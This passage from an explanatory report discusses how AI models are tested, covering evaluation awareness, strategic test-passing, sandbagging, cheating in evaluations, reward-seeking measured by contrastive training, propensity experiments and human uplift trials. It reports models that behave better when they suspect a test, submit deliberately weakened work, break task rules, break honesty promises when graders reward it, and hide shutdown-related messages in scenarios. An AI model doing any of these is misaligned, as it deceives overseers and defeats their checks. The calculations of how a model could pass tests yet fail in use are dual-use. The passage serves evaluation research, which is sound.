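More tests would not catch this model more often. With 10,000 tests, it would lower its failure rate to about 1 in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time, but would then cause only one failure. In this version, testing limits the damage better than it identifies bad models. The 37% also depends on the payoffs. If the model's payoff from each well-behaved use were even a thousandth of its payoff from a failure, its best plan would be never to fail.

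If the bad model always recognises tests, it behaves well in all 1,000 tests and fails in all 10,000 uses. A pass then leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence about the model's propensity.

A model can make a pass worthless without recognising every test. Suppose that in 1% of real uses it can be certain it is not being tested, and the rest of the time it cannot tell. Its best plan for avoiding detection is to behave well whenever it is unsure and fail only when it is certain. It would then pass every test but fail 100 times in every 10,000 real uses.

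| What a bad model does | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is bad | Failures after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at a fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Is certain of real use 1% of the time | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

More tests help if the model usually recognises tests by signs that real use never contains. If only one test in 2,000 looks like real use, a bad model that fails whenever it sees no sign of a test will pass all of 1,000 tests 61% of the time and all of 2,000 tests 37% of the time. So whether a larger test is worth running depends on whether the model recognises signs of testing or signs of real use, and a tester usually doesn't know which.

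### What the calculation leaves out

Kovařík and colleagues offer these calculations as illustrations and warn against reading them as facts about real systems. Enough tests can make the harm as small as testers like, as in the second case, only if the model never knows that it is in real use and can't do harm that testers don't notice. When Kovařík and colleagues add a harmful action that looks acceptable, a bad model never behaves well and instead either fails openly or pretends to behave well.

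The example also leaves out the cost of testing, treats all failures alike, and assumes the company doesn't look at the model again after releasing it. If the company noticed the first failure and withdrew the model, the second case could have one failure instead of 10.

Kovařík and colleagues reply to several opposing views, including the view that developers should wait for more evidence before worrying about strategic behaviour in tests. They answer that such behaviour might go unnoticed when it first appears and that remedies take time to develop. In August 2025, when their paper came out, they described models' scores on tests of this kind of awareness as not particularly impressive. The measurements from 2026 have made waiting much harder to defend.

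Others think companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about future methods, and say researchers should settle the question by building and trying them. They add that a model could also adapt to having its internals examined, though that may be harder than adapting to a benchmark.

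The opposite objection is that no test will work on a sufficiently capable system, so better tests would only create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues accept that a more capable system may find more clues about whether it is being tested, but consider the evidence for the objection far from conclusive. Their own calculation gives it considerable support, since a pass can be uninformative even if the model is sure it is in real use only 1% of the time.

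### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise a test, or its stated suspicion that it is in one. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, by counting how often its output mentions the possibility unprompted, or by looking for signs of it inside the model.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April, uses the first two methods. Four models played a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and made up the tool results. The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but the ones that people checked were false alarms.

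To find out whether the models could have recognised the tests, the team compared the tests with real use. They took logs of AISI staff working with Claude Code, a coding assistant, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks through their simulation. They then showed a model two transcripts at a time and asked which came from a test. Drug researchers can check their blinding similarly, by asking patients to guess which treatment they got.

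When the real and simulated transcripts covered the same everyday tasks, the best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily because they noticed how sensitive the tasks were. The simulated setting was therefore convincing, but the tasks made the test recognisable. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own, so part of the 62% may reflect differences in style between models.

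The rate of unprompted mentions of testing depends on how the tester counts branches. The model running the simulation could go back and start a new branch with a different approach, and it often did so after a refusal or a mention of testing. If a run has three branches and the tested model mentions a test only in the first, the rate is 0% counting only the last branch, 33% averaged over the branches, and 100% if any mention counts. Souly and colleagues measure all three. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its private reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

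Forkast gives later rates from Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, describes a search for internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was considering a test. For newer models, Anthropic had an AI judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that internal signs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The highest figure, 96%, comes from one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in AISI's December 2026 report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

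| Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Mentioned a possible test | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release), with reasoning | Mentioned a possible test | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (checkpoint) | Stated that it might be in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated that it might be in an alignment test | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of considering a test | About 29% |
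| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that awareness affected a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness affected a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | Considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

Claude Mythos 5.2 has rates of both 43% and 96%, which come from different scenarios and definitions. The rates are not on a common scale, so comparing them across laboratories would be a mistake. Even a change within one laboratory is hard to interpret. The fall from 43% to 16% between the two OpenAI models could mean that the newer model was less suspicious, or that it wrote down its suspicions less often.

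Frequent suspicion of being tested would be harmless if the model behaved the same either way. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection is fair because how much a tester should discount a pass depends on that effect. A model that in 96% of runs considers whether it is being tested, but behaves the same regardless, is easier to judge than one that considers it in 20% of runs and behaves quite differently in those.

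XenoSpectrum reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and AISI agree that models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in tests, but disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the tests.

A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's harmful actions in a test can be excused by its belief that nothing was real. The investigation followed an incident during AISI's own testing. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people affected were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The paper therefore advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

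The same asymmetry affects another round of AISI's tests, which measured whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The first three figures are evidence of a problem even if the models suspected a test. Opus 4.7's zero could mean either that it behaved well or that it recognised the test, and AISI advises caution because evaluation awareness is increasing.

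### Scores that are too low or too high

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a company will withhold any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that could score 80% but deliberately scores 45% gets released. Testers therefore can't treat a low score as an upper limit on what a model can do unless they have reason to think the model tried.

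CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings up to December 2025, reports that models could sometimes underperform on request but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Claude 3.7's planned wrong answers don't contradict this, since the test documents had given it a reason to score badly. A later case looks more spontaneous. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that submitted a deliberately weakened solution to avoid suspicion.

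A tester who can train the model can check for hidden ability by training it briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps from 45% to 80% after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. The check works best when the subject is too large to learn from a few examples, because otherwise a model that lacked the ability might improve just as much.

Models can also score too high by breaking the rules. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted any action that was outside a task's scope, or that its rules forbade, and that served as a shortcut to the goal. Every model that AISI checked attempted this in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these rates, each from 475 runs:

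| Model | Runs with attempted rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

Each rate has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, so the three OpenAI models may not differ at all. The 5-point gap between the top and bottom rows is barely statistically significant if the runs were independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. AISI found no sign that more capable models attempt it more often, but treats its rates as lower limits because the AI monitor counting attempts may have missed some.

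Attempts at rule-breaking don't necessarily inflate a score, but they make it uncertain until someone has read the transcripts. If GPT-5.6 Sol had passed half of its 475 runs, and all 60 runs with attempted rule-breaking were among the passes, its legitimate success rate would be between 37% and 50%, depending on how many of those 60 passes relied on breaking the rules. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for this reason, and to their knowledge no undetected rule-breaking has affected the results they publish.

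### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The second kind can pass any test where good behaviour obviously earns the marks, so it matters which kind a tester is dealing with.

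*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows graders' preferences or users' preferences when the two conflict. The researchers further train two copies of one model, each on roughly 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks. According to the first copy's documents, graders prefer one way of writing code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and record which style each uses.

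One of the style choices was between an explicit loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension, neither of which is more correct. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds, because a model that already uses one style 95% of the time has little room to move in percentage points.

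The two parties must want conflicting things. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models only what one party wanted, and the models inferred that others wanted the same. A model that switched to comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please users. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model could simply imitate the description.

Giving a model beliefs about the preferences through training takes much more work than stating the preferences in the prompt, but it is less likely to cause two problems. Many of the preferences are false and implausible, so a model might not believe a prompt that states them. It might also recognise the contrast as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants, as models do in transcripts the paper reproduces.

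Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models for which they knew the right answer. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified the party each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to its documents, graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points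 during training, and with about 300 runs in each condition, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

An ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader could easily have missed this. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would earn the reward, which would look good to a tester who tried only that condition.

The gap between the percentages is more informative than the percentages themselves. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The trend during training was stronger on some tasks than on others. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they show what training for capability can produce, not how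 any released model behaves.

### Making tests more realistic

The most direct remedy is to make tests look more like real use, and the AISI case study shows that this partly works. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant. Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting transcripts less test-like than transcripts from the basic version of the same testing software 74% of the time. Models also mentioned testing less often in the more realistic version.

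Realistic staging doesn't help when the task itself is suspicious. Few models have had a real chance to sabotage safety research, so a model offered one has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this would not matter if equally odd tasks came up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This is a reasonable defence of tests for situations that do occur, but a weak one for rare emergencies. More capable AI systems will also be better at both creating realistic tests and recognising them, and Kovařík and colleagues leave open which ability will improve faster.

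Tests drawn from real use avoid much of the problem. A tester can take tasks from usage logs, as Souly and colleagues did, or monitor the model while people use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had allowed that use. The institute concludes that testing before release can't be the main safeguard and favours releasing models in stages.

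If a company monitors 10,000 uses and finds no failures, the true failure rate in that kind of use is probably below 0.03%, by the rule of three. This assumes that the monitoring detects every failure. Any failures that occur also affect real people, as side effects do in Phase 4 studies of medicines already on sale.

Real use is also a poor basis for a common standard. Each company's customers bring different tasks and the logs are private, so two laboratories could report honest failure rates that nobody can compare.

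### Comparing behaviour with and without a stated test

Testers can measure the effect of awareness directly by using paired conditions. They run the same task many times, add a line identifying it as a test to half of the runs, and compare how the model behaves. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. The added line lowered the share of runs in which the model broke the rules from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

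The drop of 27 points is large enough that about 31 runs in each condition would usually detect it. Confirming a difference as small as Fable 5.1's 4 points would take about 2,400 runs in each. peralice calls the work tentative, and it took only a couple of days. It used one task and one added line, the one that had seemed most telling in an earlier experiment. A model that reads that someone is measuring its behaviour might also take the line as an instruction to follow the rules strictly. A third condition, with a plain reminder of the rules and no mention of a test, would help to show whether the model was responding to being tested or to an implied instruction.

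A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 40% of runs when it believes the task is real and in 5% when it believes it is in a test. If it already suspects a test in 20% of the runs without the added line, it breaks the rules in 33% of them, and the line lowers this to 5%. If it already suspects a test in 96% of those runs, it breaks the rules in 6.4% of them, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 points. The tester would conclude that awareness hardly matters, although the model's behaviour depends on it as much as in the first case. Testers who use paired conditions therefore need to measure how suspicious the model was without the line, and these comparisons will become less informative as models grow more suspicious.

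Despite these problems, paired conditions are the best remedy for routine use. They need no special access, and any laboratory can repeat them. The result is the difference between the two conditions, so errors that affect both equally cancel out.

### Giving testers deeper access

Evaluators can answer some questions only with the developer's help. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's, so their awareness rates for the two companies cannot be compared. Access to a model's internals can reveal a suspicion of being tested that does not appear in anything it writes, and access to earlier versions can show when a behaviour appeared. The contrastive experiments on o3 required training copies of an unreleased model, which Højmark and colleagues could do because OpenAI took part in the research.

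Deeper access can make results harder to compare. An internal reading depends on the method and on the judge that interprets it, and an outside laboratory without the same access can't check it. A reasonable minimum for a common standard would be access to the model's full reasoning during the test and permission to run paired conditions on the exact version that the company plans to release. Contrastive training probably takes too much training to repeat for every release, at about 20 million tokens of documents for each copy, but a developer could run it at a few points during training and let outside testers choose the beliefs.

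## Randomised experiments on models and on the people who use them

Testers can run a randomised experiment on a model by changing something it reads in half of its runs, chosen at random, such as by adding a line about testing. This shows how the change affects what the model does. Testers can also leave the model unchanged and randomise people, giving the model to some of them and withholding it from others. This second design, called a human uplift study, shows how access to the model affects what people can do. Both designs are called randomised trials of AI, but an uplift study doesn't measure the model's own reasoning, because its results also depend on whether people ask the model the right questions.

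### Treating each session as a subject

A model accessed through a programming interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, treats each session as a new experimental subject and calls the design a "silicon" randomised controlled trial. Each session contains only one version of a story, because a model that saw two could guess which difference the experimenter cared about and adjust its answers. Arbel also looks only at differences between conditions, since a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean the same as a person's.

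One of Arbel's experiments repeats a study by the law professor Christopher Jaeger of how ordinary people judge carelessness. Jaeger's 99 participants read accident stories in which someone had skipped a precaution. The stories varied in whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and in whether it was cheap or costly. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how sure they were, which together gave a score on a 21-point scale. Arbel gave the stories to seven models, each playing 99 invented people, and then repeated everything without the role-play. With four stories each, this came to 5,544 sessions (7 × 99 × 4 × 2).

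| Change in the story | Rise in negligence score, people | Models playing a person | Models with no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common instead of rare | 4.98 points | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution is cheap instead of costly | 1.11 (could be chance) | 4.41 | 6.75 |

People and models both gave more weight to what others usually do than to cost, which legal textbooks put first. When the models played a person, only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to cost. In that role, the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to what others usually do and four times as strongly to cost. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters.

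Jaeger published his study in 2021, so it may be in the models' training data. Comparing sessions doesn't remove this problem, because a model could reproduce the difference between conditions that Jaeger reported. But a model repeating his result would have reacted very little to cost, and these models reacted a lot. They may have learned the emphasis on cost from legal writing, as Arbel suggests, which would also be recall, though not of Jaeger's study.

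Models that correctly predict the direction of an effect in one experiment may still get it wrong in the next. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared models' predictions with the results of actual trials. The models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size.

### A thousand readings of one subject

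The main statistical objection to this design is that it treats 1,000 sessions of one model as 1,000 separate subjects. Patients differ from each other, and researchers use the spread in their results to judge what to expect from the next patient. Sessions of one model all run the same trained network, and with a fixed prompt they differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The results are like 1,000 blood pressure readings from one person, which give a very precise figure for that person but hardly any information about other people.

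Random assignment is also less necessary in experiments on models than in medicine, where it balances differences between patients that exist before treatment. Fresh sessions of one model have no such differences. In the negligence experiment, every invented person received all four stories, each in a separate session.

Suppose an experimenter estimates an effect in m models, using n sessions of each. The standard error of the average effect, as an estimate for models in general, is

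SE = √(σ²ₘ/m + σ²ₛ/(mn)),

where σₘ is how much the true effect varies between models and σₛ reflects the variation between sessions of one model. More sessions shrink only the second term.

In Arbel's role-play sessions, custom outweighed cost by an average of 4.81 points, with a 95% interval from 4.16 to 5.45. If the true gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, having only seven models adds a standard error of 4/√7, or about 1.5 points. The interval for models in general would then run from about 1.1 to 8.5, nearly six times as wide, and more sessions with the same seven models would not narrow it.

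Arbel sometimes counts models instead of sessions. In his experiment on consent, seven of eight models showed a pattern found in people, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035. If six had shown it, the p-value would have been 0.145. Even eight may overstate the number of independent observations, because the models learned from much of the same text and were not a random sample from a larger population.

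The objection does not apply when the question is about one model. A company deciding whether to release a particular version wants to know how that version behaves, and 1,000 sessions are a good sample of its behaviour with a given prompt. The problem arises when someone extends the result to other models, prompts or people.

### An experiment with 23 models and 12 features

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger experiment of this kind on propensity. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and counted unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that the people in charge would disapprove of. In one workplace, the model decides which messages a chief executive should see and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

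The researchers varied 12 features of each environment, with a few exceptions where a feature didn't fit. Six are strategic, in that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal of its own:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
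- whether its written reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to behave well or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. The 12 features have about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers set each feature at random, independently of the others, so that they could estimate all the effects without running every combination. They collected 628,653 runs.

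The researchers focused more on changes in behaviour than on its overall rate. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have only a weak preference for surviving, or it may have a general tendency not to interfere. The rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing cases where interference would save the model with cases where it wouldn't can help. The contrastive-belief experiments on o3 took a similar approach, but changed the model's beliefs by training it.

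The statistical model is the logistic curve again:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))).

Here b sets the starting rate for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's current value. Adding c to the sum multiplies the odds by eᶜ, so a feature with c = 0.69 doubles them, which raises a 5% rate to 9.5% and a 50% rate to 67%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%. The first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by only 1.2.

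The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. When giving a goal or creating a conflict had a clear effect, that effect was an increase in unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats had less consistent effects.

To compare the strategic features with the others, the researchers measured how much each group improved the model's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic features then add 60 on their own and 50 when combined with the others. The average is 55 out of a total of 100, so they get 55% of the credit. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the strategic features' actual share was between 30% and 70%.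 As the researchers acknowledge, this result is hard to interpret. The share depends on which features they chose, and replacing the date with something more influential would lower it.

Changing whether the unsanctioned action would work had only small effects on misbehaviour, which is the result most relevant to strategic behaviour. A system that acts to bring about an outcome should misbehave more when misbehaving achieves something, so Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences. However, the cue was often subtle. In one version, withholding a message was pointless because two people would meet later that day anyway, but only a calendar entry showed this, whereas conflicts over goals filled several paragraphs. A tester could check whether the models noticed the cue by asking fresh copies if the action would succeed.

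More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals, but this finding is weak. The effect shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models when the researchers left out four environments where it is debatable whether the model did anything wrong. In one of these environments, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase. Recent Claude models often asked for confirmation first, which the study counted as unsanctioned.

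### Scenarios built to produce bad behaviour

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers reworked them until some appeared. This can create false effects. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of a scenario, all with a threat to the model and all with a true failure rate of 5%. The tester runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most failures, usually two or three (10–15%). If the tester then removes the threat from that version and reruns it, the rate will fall to about 5% even if the threat had no effect.

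Running both versions again removes the effect of luck, but the tester may still have chosen wording that works only alongside the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between features fairer, but the scenarios are still not typical of real use, and the overall rate of 21% is not an estimate of how often models misbehave.

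The objection about repeated readings also applies to scenarios. The 11 environments come from only six basic situations, so even many runs are weak evidence of how well the results would carry over to a seventh. The researchers acknowledge that a more principled analysis would count a large sample from one model in one environment as a single data point, but say this would need many more environments than they could build. Instead, they gave related environments less weight.

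Some models also wrote that they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the runs that the researchers checked. The AI Security Institute notes in its investigation of Mythos 5 that when a model correctly describes its environment as simulated, it is harder to tell whether the model would act the same way in real use.

### Five principles for trials with people

In a human uplift study, the subjects are people, and the effective sample size is the number of participants. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for such trials, based on five principles. Three are construct, internal and external validity, which also apply to drug trials. The fourth, statistical conclusion validity, is whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The fifth is whether other people can see, repeat and verify the work.

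AI causes particular trouble for construct validity because it can change the task. It may raise an essay's mark by making the essay longer and more fluent, without improving the author's understanding of the subject. That is a real gain if the trial is about essay quality, but a trial of the author's understanding can no longer rely on the mark.

The main threat to internal validity is that people in the control group use AI anyway. If 20% of them do, and benefit as much as the treatment group, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8, and the trial needs about 56% more people to detect it. Classmates or colleagues can also pass on what they learned from the model. Researchers can prevent this by randomising whole classes, but pupils in the same class tend to get similar results, so the trial needs more of them. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' results, it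 needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many.

For external validity, Kelly and colleagues want researchers to record participants' experience with AI as well as their skill at the task. A result from people who have never used a chatbot may not hold for people who use one every day.

The guidelines' most demanding rule is that new claims about AI's effects should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. With that threshold, the migraine trial would need about 600 people in each group instead of 353. The rule is meant to limit false alarms, which can set bad precedents in a young field. That makes sense for claims that AI makes workers more productive. It is less clearly right for dangerous uses, where missing a real effect may do more harm than a false alarm, because a stricter threshold makes misses more likely unless the trial is larger. The guidelines soften the rule by calling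 for exact p-values and effect sizes, with labels such as "suggestive" or "strong", instead of a pass or fail. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies.

### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies or were running one. Their studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Split evenly, a trial of 110 people will usually detect only a difference of about 26 points in a success rate near 40%. The interviewees described nine problems and suggested remedies:

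| Problem | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to a goal | Finding no effect on one route doesn't rule out an effect on another | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing the comparison | Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants | Agreed comparison conditions |
| Recruiting the right people | Law students stand in for lawyers, who cost too much | Studying products that companies launch in phases |
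| Uneven and changing skill with AI | A beginner may gain nothing now and a lot after six months of practice | Measuring skill beforehand, or training everyone |
| The model changes during the trial | A model starts refusing requests that it used to accept | Fixed versions guaranteed by the provider |
| AI reaches the control group | Participants cheat, or share what they learned | Restricted laptops, and a chance to own up without penalty |
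| Expectations | Participants know whether they have AI | Hiding the groups from graders and analysts |
| Missing details | Reports don't say how long people had for the task | Fuller reports for readers with security clearance or similar access |
| Applying results to later models | Testing another model means recruiting new people | Clear baselines and fixed versions |

Paskov and colleagues class only one problem, changes to the model during a trial, as specific to AI systems. The other problems also occur in ordinary trials, although AI makes several of them worse. If the model changes for everyone at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be sound, but the trial then measures the effect of access to a changing product. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, the comparison becomes less reliable.

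The choice of comparison also determines which effect a trial measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used three groups to study whether a model could help non-experts with dangerous plans. One group worked without the model, another had it from the start, and the third worked without it on the first day and used it to revise their work on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one, a distinction that a trial with two groups would miss. Graders didn't know which group a plan came from.

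The estimate for improving a plan, though, could include the effect of extra time. People in the third group had a second day as well as the model, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. Adding a fourth group that did so could separate the two effects.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet, on laptops that blocked AI tools (76 people). Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together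 model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Participants knew which group they were in, but almost nobody else did. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group each sample came from. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
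|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who completed the programme | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The last row, which appears to show a success for AI, deserves less weight than the others because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. This happened after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that randomisation no longer balances. None of the three p-values is close to the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

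Given the main result, a modest gain from AI is quite possible, but one as large as the 21.6 percentage points Hong and colleagues expected is very unlikely. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than that, and nine successes in total are too few to measure the effect precisely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

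People with AI also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. These measures are more sensitive than final success and make some real benefit likely.

### Why a good benchmark score may not help a beginner

Biology benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. According to METR, whose staff helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write such questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

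The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, so poor questions alone can't explain the result. A trial like this measures the model and its user together, so it can't by itself show which of them was at fault.

An experiment on users can also hide an improvement in the model. Suppose a model answers well-phrased questions correctly 90% of the time, but beginners phrase their questions well only 30% of the time and carry out a correct answer properly half the time. Beginners using the model then complete a step 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5% of the time. A model that never made a mistake would raise this only to 15%. Testing the model directly is a better way to find out whether its reasoning has improved.

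Only a trial with people can show whether those who use a model with a higher benchmark score on troubleshooting questions have more success in the laboratory.

### Running a trial about twice a year

METR reports that four new frontier models were released during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the models that three companies offered that summer. The results appeared in February 2026, when the newest of those models was about six months old.

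Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too little time for a trial like this. METR proposes to keep testing every model with benchmarks and to run in-depth trials about twice a year, more often later, to check what the benchmark scores mean. If models with a certain score gave beginners little help, a new model with a similar score probably won't help them much either. A much higher score would be outside the range the trial had checked.

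This is a sensible use of trials, but it would take a while to establish how well a benchmark predicts their results. Three years of trials at this rate would give six results. If each tested one model, even a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and effects on people would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. People would also be getting better at using AI, so a larger effect in a later trial might be due to the users and not the model. Including an older model in each new trial would help to separate the two. The benchmark also needs to be hard enough that new models don't reach the maximum score, and METR says that AI beats most benchmarks within months.

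The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. It also says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true of the practical arrangements, but measuring each model's effect requires a separate group of participants for each. The difference between two good models is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so detecting it would take many more people.

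Researchers can study some questions faster. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often launch products in phases anyway. If the order doesn't depend on users' skill or motivation, researchers can compare people who already have the new model with those still waiting for it. METR also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. With either approach, researchers would still need long trials for skills that take weeks to learn.

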